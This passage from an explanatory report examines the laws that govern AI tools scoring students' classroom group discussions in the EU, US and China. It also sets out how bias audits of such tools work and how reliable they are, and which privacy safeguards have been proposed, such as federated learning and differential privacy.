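A vendor that provides a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the data for bias, document how the system works, and design it so that people can oversee it. The school has lighter duties. It must follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell students that it is using AI to help make decisions about them, as the European Commission's *Article 26* summarises. A public school must also register its use and assess the effect on fundamental rights before starting, and it can reuse parts of its GDPR assessment for the rights assessment.

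None of these duties applies to education yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will now apply to the uses on the education list from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products, such as machinery or lifts, from 2 August 2028. The regulation did not postpone the ban on inferring emotions.

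The high-risk rules generally don't apply to a scoring system that a vendor puts on the market before 2 December 2027, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, which would normally include state schools, must still comply by 2 August 2030. A private school could therefore keep using an unchanged older system indefinitely. A vendor that replaces its language model every few months may find it hard to argue that the design hasn't changed significantly.

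The delay is partly due to missing technical standards, which would tell vendors in detail how to comply. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date.

The Omnibus now makes it easier for schools to check AI systems for bias. The GDPR treats ethnicity and health as sensitive data, which made it legally awkward to check whether a system works equally well for Black or disabled students. Providers of high-risk systems already had special permission to use such data to find and correct bias. The Omnibus extends this permission to schools and to providers of other systems, including feedback tools. The sensitive data must be strictly necessary, other data must be inadequate for the purpose, and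 nobody may pass the sensitive data to other parties. Schools don't have to run these checks. Gender isn't on the sensitive list, so schools could already compare boys and girls under the ordinary rules.

### Student records and children's data in the United States

The main federal law on student records, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974, applies to schools and universities that receive federal education money. It lets parents see their child's education records and control many disclosures, and these rights pass to students at 18 or when they enter college. A transcript or score counts as an education record if it relates directly to a student and is maintained by the school or someone acting for it, so copies on a vendor's servers would normally count.

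Under FERPA, a school doesn't need parents' consent to share student records with a vendor if it can treat the vendor as a "school official". To qualify, the vendor must do work that staff would otherwise do, stay under the school's direct control in how it uses the records, and use them only for the purpose for which it received them. Parents have no right under FERPA to opt out of this. FERPA no longer restricts the data once the vendor has properly removed everything that could identify a student, though redaction tools often miss some names.

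When a record covers several students, FERPA lets a parent see only the part about their own child. The Department of Education's guidance on videos adds that if a school can't separate the students without destroying the meaning, the parents of each student may see the whole recording. This exception could well apply to group discussions, since one student's answer often makes no sense without another's question.

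A parent can also ask the school to correct a record that is inaccurate or misleading, but can't use this procedure to dispute a teacher's judgement in grading. Ben's parents would have a good claim if the software credited his remarks to Ana, but probably not if it transcribed him correctly and rated his reasoning as weak. The Supreme Court decided in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that families can't sue under FERPA. They can complain to the Department, whose most severe penalty is withdrawing federal money.

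For children under 13, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) applies to the vendor. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) amended its COPPA rule in 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. The rule already treated audio of a child's voice as personal information, and the amended version adds biometric identifiers, including voiceprints, that can be used to recognise a person automatically. It also prohibits companies from keeping children's data indefinitely and requires separate parental consent before they disclose it to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC stated that disclosing data to train AI isn't integral.

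Normally a company needs a parent's consent to collect this information. Under long-standing FTC guidance, a school can consent in the parents' place if the company uses the data only for the school's educational purposes. The vendor could therefore rely on the school's consent to score the discussions, but not to develop other products with them. The FTC proposed adding the school exception to the rule but left it out in 2025, partly because the Department of Education was planning changes to FERPA.

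The FTC has brought cases on both points. In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over claims that included keeping children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely. In the same year, the FTC imposed a $6 million penalty on Edmodo, a classroom platform, which had used children's data for advertising and left schools to obtain parents' consent without telling them properly what that involved. (The company couldn't pay, so the FTC suspended the penalty.)

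### State laws

State laws vary much more. Under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, a private organisation needs a written release before it collects a voiceprint. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless one. Since a 2024 amendment, repeated collection from the same person in the same way counts as a single violation. A vendor that negligently took voiceprints from 120 students without releases would risk $120,000 in total, rather than $120,000 for every lesson.

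The Illinois law doesn't apply to public bodies, and it exempts some of their contractors, so a public school's vendor might argue that it is exempt too. A different Illinois law covers part of this gap by requiring school districts to get written permission from a parent, or from an adult student, before they collect biometric information. Districts can't withhold services from a student who refuses. New York's education commissioner banned face recognition in schools in 2023 but left decisions about other biometric technology to each district. A voiceprint system could therefore need written permission in Illinois but only a district's approval in New York.

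California's law on school software prohibits companies from selling pupils' information, using it to target advertisements, or building profiles of pupils for anything other than school purposes. The law would allow a collaboration score used for grading because, although the score is a profile, grading is a school purpose. In *As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag*, a Brookings Institution article, Hurkadli and Stewart argue that policy hasn't kept up with surveillance in American classrooms.

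### Unequal scores and discrimination law

American and European law differ in how they would treat software that misinterprets Black students more often than other students and gives them lower scores as a result, even if nobody intended this.

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits race discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), private individuals can sue under it only for intentional discrimination. Complaints about unintended effects depend on federal agencies, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to deprioritise such cases, and in December 2025 the Department of Justice repealed its own Title VI rules against unjustified unequal effects. A student whose accent causes speech-recognition errors therefore has little chance of succeeding under Title VI. A scoring prompt that included each student's race would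 be much easier to challenge, because the school or vendor would be treating students differently on purpose.

Disabled students have a stronger position because Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act require schools to make reasonable changes to their practices. A student who stammers could ask the school to assess them in another way, without having to prove that anyone meant to disadvantage them. The Equal Educational Opportunities Act of 1974, which students can enforce in court, also requires public schools to take appropriate action to overcome language barriers. Courts have not yet tested whether a biased transcript breaches that duty.

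The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 covers education and prohibits indirect discrimination. A school discriminates indirectly if an apparently neutral practice puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage without good justification, even if the school didn't intend it. Once a student has shown facts that suggest discrimination, the school has to prove that there was none.

Robin Pocornie, a Black student at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, complained that exam software often failed to detect her face. In 2022, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found enough evidence to presume discrimination and asked the university to disprove it. In 2023, the institute concluded that the university had done so, but that it should have handled her complaint more carefully. The presumption helped her get a hearing, but the university held the records that decided the case. A student disputing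 a collaboration score would be in the same position, because the school and the vendor hold the recordings, the labels and other students' results.

### China's rules on faces and children

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, treats biometric information as sensitive. During the Nanjing dispute, China's official platform for correcting rumours about education explained that an organisation may process such information only for a specific purpose, where there is sufficient need, and with separate consent. Agreeing to a university's general terms isn't enough. This is why, when Nanjing University said it did not collect face data without "authorisation", it mattered whose authorisation it meant.

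Separate measures on face recognition took effect in June 2025. An organisation can't make face recognition the only way to verify identity if another method exists. A university that takes attendance by face recognition would therefore also have to accept another method, such as a student card. These measures don't cover voices, so a voiceprint falls under the general rule on biometric information.

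The law is stricter for children under 14. It treats all their personal information as sensitive and requires a parent's consent to process it. For the class of 12- and 13-year-olds, this would include the transcripts and scores as well as the voiceprints. COPPA, the federal law on children's data, would protect only the 12-year-olds in that class, even if they shared a microphone with 13-year-olds.

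### What falls between the rules?

One gap in the law concerns scores for a whole table. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the AI Act's definition of emotion recognition seems to cover individuals but not groups. Software that reports "table 3 is bored" might therefore be lawful even though software that reports "Ana is bored" is not, and a teacher looking at four students may be able to tell at a glance who is meant. Nanjing's heads-up rate raises the same difficulty, since a count of 88 raised heads identifies nobody. But if a table's score counts toward each member's mark, the school is grading individuals, and the high-risk rules should apply.

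Traits that software infers from speech are harder to classify. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice decided that data can be sensitive if someone could deduce a sensitive fact from it. In that case, a public official's declaration named a partner, which could reveal the official's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a label suggesting that a student has a speech disorder would probably count as health data. But "weak English" and "low confidence" aren't on the GDPR's list of sensitive data, and a teacher is more likely to see and act on them. In the United States, the FTC considered adding data derived from a child's voice to its definition of personal information in 2025 and decided against it. The definition therefore covers a vendor's guess about a child's mood only when the guess is combined with something that identifies the child, such as a name or an account.

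People who are mentioned in a recording, or who appear in it but aren't students, have the weakest protection. FERPA gives rights over a record to the students it is about and their parents, so a brother who never attended the school has no rights under it when a student mentions that he failed a class. The GDPR covers him, but he is unlikely to learn that the recording exists, and the school needn't inform him if that would take disproportionate effort. Protection for teachers is also uneven. California requires the consent of the teacher and the principal before anyone records in a classroom, while the EU's draft guidelines exclude software for training teachers from the education list and refer it to the rules on employment.

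The rights of students at the same table can also conflict. Suppose Ana's parents want the full recording to challenge her score, and Ben's parents want the school to erase his voice from it. Under the GDPR, giving Ana a copy must not harm the rights of others, and Ben's right to erasure does not apply where someone needs the data for a legal claim. The school would have to weigh the two requests itself. If it erased Ben's half of the conversation first, Ana's parents could no longer check whether the software had credited her remarks to him.

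## How is such a system audited for bias, and how far can the audit be trusted?

A bias audit is a systematic test of whether a system works equally well for different groups of people. To audit software that scores group work, an auditor needs the software's score for each student, a more reliable score to compare it with (usually an expert's), and a record of which of the compared groups each student belongs to. The calculations are then simple, but it is harder to choose which of many possible gaps to measure and to find enough students to measure it on. Nearly all the research on these problems concerns software that predicts dropout, test scores or answers to maths problems. The same statistics apply to group work, though group work adds its own complication.

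### Five measures, one set of students

The counts in this table are invented. Software has given 300 students a high, middle or low score for building on their teammates' ideas. Experts have watched the same discussions and decided which students really did.

| Software's score | Group A, experts say yes | Group A, experts say no | Group B, experts say yes | Group B, experts say no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
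| High | 40 | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| Middle | 40 | 20 | 4 | 12 |
| Low | 20 | 80 | 4 | 64 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 20 | 80 |

The school gives credit for a middle or high score. In Group A, 100 students get credit, and 80 of them deserve it. In Group B, 32 get credit, and 16 of them deserve it.

**Statistical parity** compares the share of each group that gets credit:

100/200 − 32/100 = 50% − 32% = a gap of 18 points

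**Equalized odds** compares two rates. The true positive rate is another name for recall (here, the share of deserving students who get credit), and the false positive rate is the share of undeserving students who get it by mistake:

true positive rate: 80/100 and 16/20, or 80% in both groups
false positive rate: 20/100 and 16/80, or 20% in both groups

**Predictive parity** compares the groups' predictive value, which is another name for precision (here, the share of credited students who deserve it):

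80/100 − 16/32 = 80% − 50% = a gap of 30 points

The software satisfies equalized odds, but it fails statistical parity because it gives Group A more credit, and it fails predictive parity because its credit is much less reliable for Group B. These results differ because the experts said yes to half of Group A and only a fifth of Group B. When groups differ like this, software with equal odds can't also have equal predictive value unless it never gives credit by mistake.

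All three results depend on the cut-off. If only a high score earned credit, the true positive rate would be 40 per cent in Group A and 60 per cent in Group B, and the false positive rates would be 0 and 5 per cent. A **ROC curve** (receiver operating characteristic) plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible cut-off. The area under it, the **AUC**, is the chance that the system ranks a randomly chosen deserving student above a randomly chosen undeserving one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.84 for both groups here, so the **difference in AUC** is zero.

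Two curves can cross and still have the same area beneath them. **ABROCA**, the absolute between-ROC area, therefore measures the space between the curves, whichever one is on top:

ABROCA = ∫ |ROC_A(t) − ROC_B(t)| dt, for false positive rates t from 0 to 1

ABROCA is only 0.016 for the invented students, even though deserving students in Group A are 20 percentage points less likely than those in Group B to get credit under the strict cut-off. It averages the gap between the groups over every false positive rate, including rates no school would tolerate, so a large gap in a narrow range hardly affects it.

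Fairness measures can also disagree on real data. Le Quy, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of group fairness measures in student performance prediction problems*, trained six models on the records of 20,798 American law students to predict who would pass the bar exam, and compared white and non-white students. Of the six, naive Bayes had the smallest gaps in predictive value (0.013) and ABROCA (0.032), but the largest in statistical parity (0.525) and equalized odds (0.81, on a scale that goes up to 2). A vendor could publish the model's ABROCA and a critic its 52-point gap in predicted passes, and both would be accurate.

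A perfect fairness result may not mean much either. AdaFair, a method designed to be fair, had no gap on statistical parity or equalized odds. Its accuracy was 89 per cent, about the share of students who passed. But its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy for students who passed and students who failed, was 50 per cent, so it must have predicted that almost everyone would pass. A tool that gave every student full marks for group work would also have no gap on these measures.

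The choice of measure should depend on how a mistake affects a student. If an "off-task" label gets students into trouble, the false positive rate matters most. If the software points out students who need help, the true positive rate matters more, because a teacher won't notice the ones it misses. Statistical parity has drawn criticism because it can push groups that really differ towards the same result. But it is the only one of the five that doesn't use the experts' verdicts, so only it can show a gap when the experts and the software share a bias.

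### When chance looks like bias

An auditor checks a sample of students, and a different sample would give a different answer. If the software is wrong about 30 per cent of the students checked, the 95 per cent margin of error depends on how many there were:

20 students: 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 20) ≈ 20 points
400 students: 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 400) ≈ 4.5 points

With 20 students checked in the smaller group, its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 50 per cent. The difference between the two groups' error rates has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points, nearly all of it due to the smaller group. Checking 4,000 students from the larger group instead of 400 would only reduce the margin to 20 points.

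Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026), in *Beyond “Biased or Not”*, examined how badly this can mislead an auditor. They simulated classifiers that treat two groups identically, so any gap between the groups had to be due to chance. They took correct yes-or-no labels for 1,000 or 10,000 cases and assigned as few as ten cases to the smaller group. They flipped each label with the same probability in both groups to imitate a classifier's mistakes, then calculated the gap in false positive rates. They repeated this 100 times for each combination of settings.

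In one setting, the smaller group had ten of the 1,000 cases, 30 per cent of the correct labels were "yes", and the classifier was wrong 10 per cent of the time. The middle 90 per cent of the gaps between the groups ran from −0.115 to 0.188. An auditor with only one sample could have reported a bias of 19 points against the smaller group or 11 points against the larger one, even though there was none.

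To simulate AUC, the researchers drew scores for the "yes" and "no" cases from two bell curves, the same pair for both groups, and set the curves further apart for a more accurate classifier. These are some of the results for a group of ten in a dataset of 1,000, where a negative gap makes the classifier look worse for the smaller group:

| True AUC in both groups | Share of "yes" cases in both groups | Middle 90% of measured gaps in AUC |
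|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10% | −0.561 to 0.404 |
| 0.6 | 40% | −0.232 to 0.286 |
| 0.9 | 10% | −0.339 to 0.121 |

The widest ranges occur when a group has very few "yes" cases. If 10 per cent of ten cases are "yes", there is one "yes" case, and the group's AUC is the share of the nine "no" cases that it outscores, so one unlucky score can badly distort the result. When the true AUC is 0.9, the measured value can rise by at most 0.1 but can fall much further, so the largest chance errors make the classifier look biased against the smaller group. A low share of "yes" cases is common in group work, where few remarks are disagreements or off-task.

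Choi and colleagues point out that a gap against the majority that appears by chance can also lead to harm. If a developer adjusts the model to remove it, the adjustment creates a real bias against the minority.

A 2022 study by Zhang and others tested software that detects self-regulated learning (how students plan and check their own work). It reported that one detector did "somewhat" better for Hispanic students than for white students, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80. Only 18 of the 72 students were Hispanic. If each had supplied one case, and half the cases were positive, the usual formula would give that 0.81 a margin of error of about ±0.2, 20 times the reported difference. Several cases per student would narrow the margin, but by less than the number of cases suggests.

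### Intervals, and where they fail

Choi and colleagues recommend publishing a confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the gap, instead of a single number. For gaps between two percentages, they use Newcombe's method, which combines the plausible range for each group's rate. If software is wrong about 6 of 20 minority students and 80 of 400 others, the gap is 10 points, but the interval runs from about −6 to 32, so the software could be slightly more accurate for minority students or much less accurate.

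AUC isn't a percentage of cases, so auditors use bootstrapping to measure the uncertainty in the gap in AUC between groups. A computer draws a new sample at random from the students in the audit, in which some may be picked more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the gap and repeats the process thousands of times. The spread of the results estimates how much the gap would vary between real samples.

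They demonstrated both methods on a model that predicts whether university students will graduate, using records of 3,630 students. The false positive rate was 6.3 points higher for women than for men, with an interval from −2.8 to 15.3. The difference in AUC was 0.032, with an interval from −0.004 to 0.069. Since both intervals include zero, the data can't rule out equal performance.

The interval for the AUC gap is probably too narrow. The researchers tested the model on 30 per cent of the students, or about 1,090, but each bootstrap sample had 3,630. If they drew these samples from the test students, they calculated the interval as though they had tested more than three times as many students as they had. If they drew them from all the students, most of the sampled students had been used to train the model. A standard approximation for 1,090 students gives an interval from about −0.03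 to 0.10, which still includes zero but has an upper limit about 50 per cent higher than the published one.

Choi and colleagues also suggest bootstrapping when a school can't collect more data, partly because collecting more from marginalized students means watching them more closely. This is sound advice for groups of moderate size. For very small groups, *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) reports that bootstrap intervals tend to be off-centre and too narrow. Resampling adds no new information to a small sample. In the group of ten with a single "yes" case, about 35 per cent of bootstrap samples would contain no "yes" case (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), leaving the AUC undefined.

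A group's error rate can also be based on only some of its students. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) evaluates ways of correcting early warning systems, which predict which students will struggle, when a vendor controls the model. One group consisted of 42 students whose gender was unknown. The original system's true positive rate for them was 0.667, with an interval from 0.44 to 0.88. Only 18 of the 42 were students whom the system should have flagged, and the published rates are consistent with 12 correct flags among those 18. Equalized odds always splits a group by whether students should have been flagged, so it needs more students than a simple comparison of accuracy.

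### How ABROCA behaves, and a test for it

ABROCA has a further weakness, which is that chance can only make it larger. Borchers and Baker (2025), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated a classifier with a true AUC of 0.8 for two groups of equal size and no difference between their ROC curves. The true ABROCA was zero. These are the typical values they measured in 1,000 repetitions:

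| Cases in the test set | Median ABROCA with no true bias |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |

With 100 cases, even the lower end of the 95 per cent range for a fair model's ABROCA was 0.03, so an auditor who expects a value near zero would wrongly find bias almost every time. The distortion was worse when 90 per cent of the cases belonged to one group or had the same correct label, and worst when both were true. The ABROCA for the invented students above was 0.016, which would be too small to detect in a sample of 300.

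When the two groups' AUCs were far apart, ABROCA came close to the difference between them as the sample grew, so it added little to that simpler measure. It is most useful when the groups' ROC curves cross, but in small samples the curves can cross by chance, which inflates it. Borchers and Baker advise caution in using ABROCA to decide how biased a model is, though they don't reject it.

Borchers, in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025), proposes a way to tell a real ABROCA from a chance one. No standard statistical distribution fitted the simulated values, so he uses a randomization test:

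1. Calculate the ABROCA between the two groups.
2. Shuffle the group labels among the cases at random and calculate it again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times.
4. Count how often a shuffled value exceeds the original. This proportion is the p-value.

If the groups make no difference, the original value should look like the shuffled ones. Borchers then measured the test's power, the chance that it detects a real bias. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent. With 1,000 cases split evenly between the groups, the test reached that level only if the true AUCs differed by 0.1 or more. For a difference of 0.05, it often needed well over 2,000 cases. When one group made up 90 per cent of the cases, power was low even with a difference of 0.1 and 2,000 cases.

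A school can check fewer students if it samples equal numbers from each group instead of sampling at random. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives guidance on how many people an audit needs when the groups differ in size. By the usual formula, detecting the difference between 80 and 70 per cent accuracy with 80 per cent power takes about 290 students from each of two groups. If the auditor samples at random and one group is a tenth of the school, it takes about 180 students from that group and 1,600 others. Equal sampling therefore requires about a third as many students, provided that the smaller group has at least 290 members.

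### Hundreds of remarks from a few dozen students

These calculations assume that the cases are independent. In group work they are not, because remarks are nested within students, and students within teams. An approximate formula shows how much evidence is left:

effective number of cases = remarks / (1 + (remarks per student − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ (rho) is the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike the errors on one student's remarks are. It is 0 if they are unrelated, and 1 if the software gets either all or none of a student's remarks right. For 600 remarks by 30 students, 20 each:

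| ρ | Effective number of cases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 600 |
| 0.04 | 341 |
| 0.2 | 125 |
| 0.5 | 57 |
| 1 | 30 |

Studies of group work so far suggest that ρ is low. In the ETS test of typed chat, Hao and colleagues estimated how much agreement varied between people and between teams, and their figures imply a ρ of about 0.03 to 0.05. Southwell's team found similarly little variation between students in transcription errors. But both samples were narrow, and ρ would be higher in a class where one accent causes most of the errors. Some measures also apply to a whole group, so each group counts as one case. For example, a class of 32 in groups of four gives eight scores for how evenly students share the talk.

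To account for nesting, Hao and colleagues drew teams at random with replacement, then drew people with replacement from each chosen team and kept all of each person's messages. They recalculated the kappas, repeated the process 1,000 times and took the middle 95 per cent of the results as the intervals. Resampling single messages would have averaged out each person's quirks and made the intervals too narrow.

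For the negotiation task, where the results were least even, the intervals are wide. The table gives GPT-4o's kappa with the expert minus the second human's kappa with the expert:

| Group | Messages | Difference in kappa | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,795 | +0.118 | 0.027 to 0.220 |
| Black | 253 | −0.031 | −0.154 to 0.068 |
| Hispanic | 106 | +0.167 | −0.031 to 0.326 |
| Asian | 176 | −0.158 | −0.272 to −0.012 |

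Hao and colleagues describe GPT-4o's agreement for Black participants as comparable to a human's. The interval is compatible with both that and a model that is 0.15 worse. A school would also want an interval for the difference between groups. The White and Black results differ by 0.149, and the margin of error is about 0.147 if they are treated as independent, so it is unclear whether agreement really differs between the groups.

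Borchers's randomization test needs a similar change before anyone uses it on collaborative work. The auditor should shuffle the group labels among students, so that all of one student's remarks keep the same label. Shuffling the labels among individual remarks would make a few unusual students look like a difference between groups.

Students are also grouped into classes, which can affect bias measures. In *Hierarchical Dependencies in Classroom Settings Influence Algorithmic Bias Metrics* (2024), Belitz, Lee and colleagues studied a model that predicts maths test scores from how often students try to trick the tutoring program MATHia into giving them answers. Using data on 3,964 students in 267 classrooms, they compared the usual bias measures with versions that allow each classroom its own average. The usual measures overstated the gap between boys' and girls' predicted scores by 36 per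 cent and understated some gaps in accuracy by up to a fifth. They judged the classroom effect small overall.

One step in their analysis is harder to accept. They recalculated the gaps between racial groups using only groups that differed significantly from African American students, the largest group. Among students who scored 500 or more, on a scale from 440 to 560, the gap in prediction error shrank from 12.3 points to 1.9. Where no group differed significantly, the gap became zero, and they interpreted this as equal error rates. Choi and colleagues warn against this because a non-significant result in a small group often means only that there were too few students to detect a difference.

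The smallest groups may drop out of an audit. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias on Bayesian Knowledge Tracing and Carelessness Detectors* (Zambrano, Zhang and Baker, 2024) tested two other models on MATHia data and concluded that performance was "close to equal" across groups. The district had 5,856 students, four of them Native American. The study left out any combination of characteristics, such as race and gender, that had fewer than ten students. This was sensible, since one student could have swung the result, but the finding that the models are fair does not cover the students in those combinations. Results for the remaining small groups were also less reliable than they looked. Students solved 1,425 problem steps each on average, so a group of ten could supply about 14,000 cases and a very stable AUC, even though the data came from only ten people.

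### What a full audit would test

Most audits only compare a model's output with experts' labels. Baker and Hawn, in *Algorithmic Bias in Education*, review research on how bias can enter at every stage, from collecting the data to using the results. In one of their examples, a model is built to spot disengaged students so that teachers can help them, but a school then uses it to assign participation grades. An accuracy test done before the sale can't detect this change in use.

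A full audit of a collaboration tool would follow the same students through every stage:

| Stage | What to compare between groups |
|---|---|
| Consent and recording | Who is missing from the data, since refusals may be uneven |
| Speaker identification | How many of each student's remarks the system credits to the right person |
| Transcription | Dropped, added and substituted words, counted separately |
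| Labels | Agreement with experts, plus students' own review of their labels |
| Score | The average difference between the system's score and an expert's, and its direction |
| Teacher's use | The marks teachers give with and without seeing the score |

The most informative design replaces people with software one step at a time. People first transcribe and label a set of recordings. The software then labels the human transcripts, then its own transcripts, and finally also identifies the speakers. If a gap between groups appears only when the software uses its own transcripts, the speech recogniser caused it, and rewriting the labelling prompt probably won't remove it. Ezema and colleagues carried out the transcript and label steps for tutors, so they could trace the unequal labels to the automatic transcripts.

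The essay-scoring framework behind Hao and colleagues' checks starts with a comparison of average human and machine scores for each demographic group. They left this step out because a label such as "sharing information" isn't a score, and nobody appears to have done it for group work. It is the most important check for a product that grades students, because it would reveal errors that consistently raise or lower one demographic group's scores.

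Checking the last row would require an experiment. Teachers could mark the same recorded discussions, with a random half seeing the software's score first. If those teachers' marks are closer to the score even where it is wrong, human review gives little protection. The auditor could also check whether teachers correct wrong scores equally often for all groups, since a confident student who complains may get a correction that a quieter student with the same wrong score doesn't.

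The audit would apply only to the version tested. A vendor that switches to a new speech recogniser or language model would have to repeat at least the stages that depend on it.

### Has any product had one?

No vendor or university appears to have published a bias audit of a collaboration tool in use. Companies do explain individual scores. Breakout Learning, for example, shows students a score, from 0 to 4 for discussion quality, along with the AI's reasoning, so a student can notice that the software misquoted a remark. Checking whether the software misquotes one demographic group more often than another requires everyone's scores, which the vendor has, and a record of everyone's group, which the university usually has.

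Large audits of software already in use on students are possible when one body can bring the data together. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) examines a system the Dutch government used to choose which students to check for grant misuse. The auditors used a tool that sorts people into clusters without data on their ethnicity, then looks for clusters that the system treats differently. The system rated 50 per cent of students in one cluster as high-risk, compared with 3 and 19 per cent in the other two. Students in that cluster were more often in vocational education and lived closer to their parents, and the algorithm used both facts to calculate risk, so a gap was to be expected. The auditors could also compare these characteristics with migration background, using data on 248,650 students.

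A collaboration tool wouldn't need nearly that many. The Michigan State course that Breakout Learning features has almost 1,200 students a year. If 120 of them belonged to a minority group and the auditor checked one remark from every student, the audit could reliably detect only accuracy gaps of about 12 points or more. Checking ten remarks from each of those 120 students and from each of 120 others would lower that threshold to about 6 points, if errors cluster as weakly as they did at ETS. Experts would have to label 2,400 remarks by hand.

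## Which safeguards have been proposed, and what does each protect?

An audit can find a gap between groups, but it doesn't close the gap or protect recordings. Other safeguards are meant to reduce such gaps, keep recordings from the wrong people, or limit the harm a wrong score can do. Researchers have tested few of them on group work, so much of the evidence comes from software that predicts grades, dropout or graduation.

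### Collecting and keeping less

Most privacy safeguards protect against some people but not others, so a school needs to know whether it is worried about hackers, the vendor, its own administrators or a student's classmates.

Not collecting the data is the only safeguard that works against all of these risks. For example, a system could record who spoke when but never the words. *Long-Term Conversation Analysis* (2024) describes an attempt to do this outside classrooms, using portable recorders that store a few acoustic measurements instead of the sound. The researchers then try to recover the words and the speakers' identities from those measurements, so a higher word error rate means the words are better protected. They also check whether software can still work out when each person was talking, because the measurements need to remain useful as well as private.

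Timing data alone would be enough to chart each student's share of the talk or spot a silent group. It would also avoid unfairness from bad transcripts, though software could still assign short remarks to the wrong speaker. But a school could no longer tell an explanation from a joke, and a grade based on timing alone would reward talkativeness even more than current scores do.

*ArguScale* (2026), a tool for following several live discussions at once, sorts its cues by whether they come from the words, the way people speak or the timing of their turns. This sorting suggests which cues a tool could detect without analysing what students say. Interruptions can be detected from timing, but disagreement needs the words. ArguScale uses all three sources. It disguises voices while keeping the vocal qualities it analyses, but it also transcribes speech with Deepgram, a commercial service, so personal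 remarks, such as one about someone's brother, would still end up in a transcript.

Processing recordings on a computer in the classroom keeps them from the vendor, but not from the school. Transcription is likely to be less accurate, because a small machine has to run a smaller speech recogniser. Retraining on children's speech may recover some of that accuracy, since it helped the smallest Whisper model most. Wearable recorders are more limited in computing power, memory and battery life, which *Long-Term Conversation Analysis* gives as a reason for not encrypting speech on them.

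Deleting recordings early protects them from theft and later reuse. Liu, Shakya and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing privacy in learning analytics using differential privacy*, cite the 2023 attack on the file-transfer program MOVEit, which exposed nearly 1.7 million records from more than 800 educational institutions. Attackers cannot steal recordings that a school has already deleted. However, a student who says the software misquoted them needs the audio to prove it. A reasonable compromise is to delete the audio after a fixed period, such as two weeks, unless a student has challenged a label. The transcript would still show how the student phrases things, so it needs a deletion date too.

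Separate access levels let a teacher see the charts without letting everyone hear the recordings. This fits the preferences of the Monash nursing students, since most would share their data with other teachers but few would share it with university administrators. Access controls can't stop an authorised person from capturing a screen, which is how the Nanjing picture leaked. They also do little to stop classmates from identifying students, because classmates know who sat at which table.

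### Federated learning

In federated learning, schools share changes to a model instead of their students' records. This protects against a developer who wants to collect all the records in one place, or a thief who breaks into that place.

Khalil, Shakya and Liu (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Data-Driven Education*, used federated learning to predict grades from the records of 395 secondary-school students and dropout from those of 4,424 university students. They divided the records among three simulated sites. The federated models did slightly worse than ordinary ones, especially on the smaller dataset, where one model's recall fell by 6.6 per cent. *Privacy-Preserving Personalization in Education* (2025) mentions a 2024 comparison by van Haastrecht and others in which federated models did about as well as centralised ones.

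Khalil and colleagues also deliberately flipped about half of the training labels at one site. Federated learning handled this better than ordinary training, perhaps because the other two sites still had clean labels.

Khalil and colleagues measured only accuracy and resistance to sabotage, so their results don't show that federated learning protects students. In an experiment on federated speech models, researchers recovered speakers' age group and accent from changes to the models, which suggests that a school shouldn't rely on federated learning alone. It also doesn't protect students whose own school misuses their recordings.

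### Differential privacy in a class of 30

Differential privacy hides any one person's contribution to a published result by adding random noise. Its definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data. A method M is differentially private if, for every possible set of results T:

Pr[M(D) in T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in T]

The number ε (epsilon) is called the privacy budget. At ε = 1, a result can be at most about 2.7 times as likely with a student's real data as with different data in its place, so someone who sees the result learns little about that student. At ε = 10, the limit is about 22,000 times, which gives almost no protection in theory, although Liu and colleagues describe values between 1 and 10 as a reasonable balance for machine learning.

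The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity, which is the most that one person's data can change the result:

typical size of the noise = sensitivity / ε

Suppose a class has 30 students, four of whom are still learning English. The school wants to publish the average collaboration score of each group, on a scale from 0 to 100. One student's score could change the average of 26 students by at most 100/26, or 3.8 points, but the average of four students by 25 points. The last row of the table adds a school district with 400 English learners:

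| Group | Students | Typical noise at ε = 1 | Typical noise at ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English learners in the class | 4 | 25 points | 2.5 points |
| Their classmates | 26 | 3.8 points | 0.4 points |
| English learners in the district | 400 | 0.25 points | 0.03 points |

If the English learners really averaged 55, the school might publish 30 or 80. The noise would exceed 75 points one time in 20. The classmates' figure would usually still be usable.

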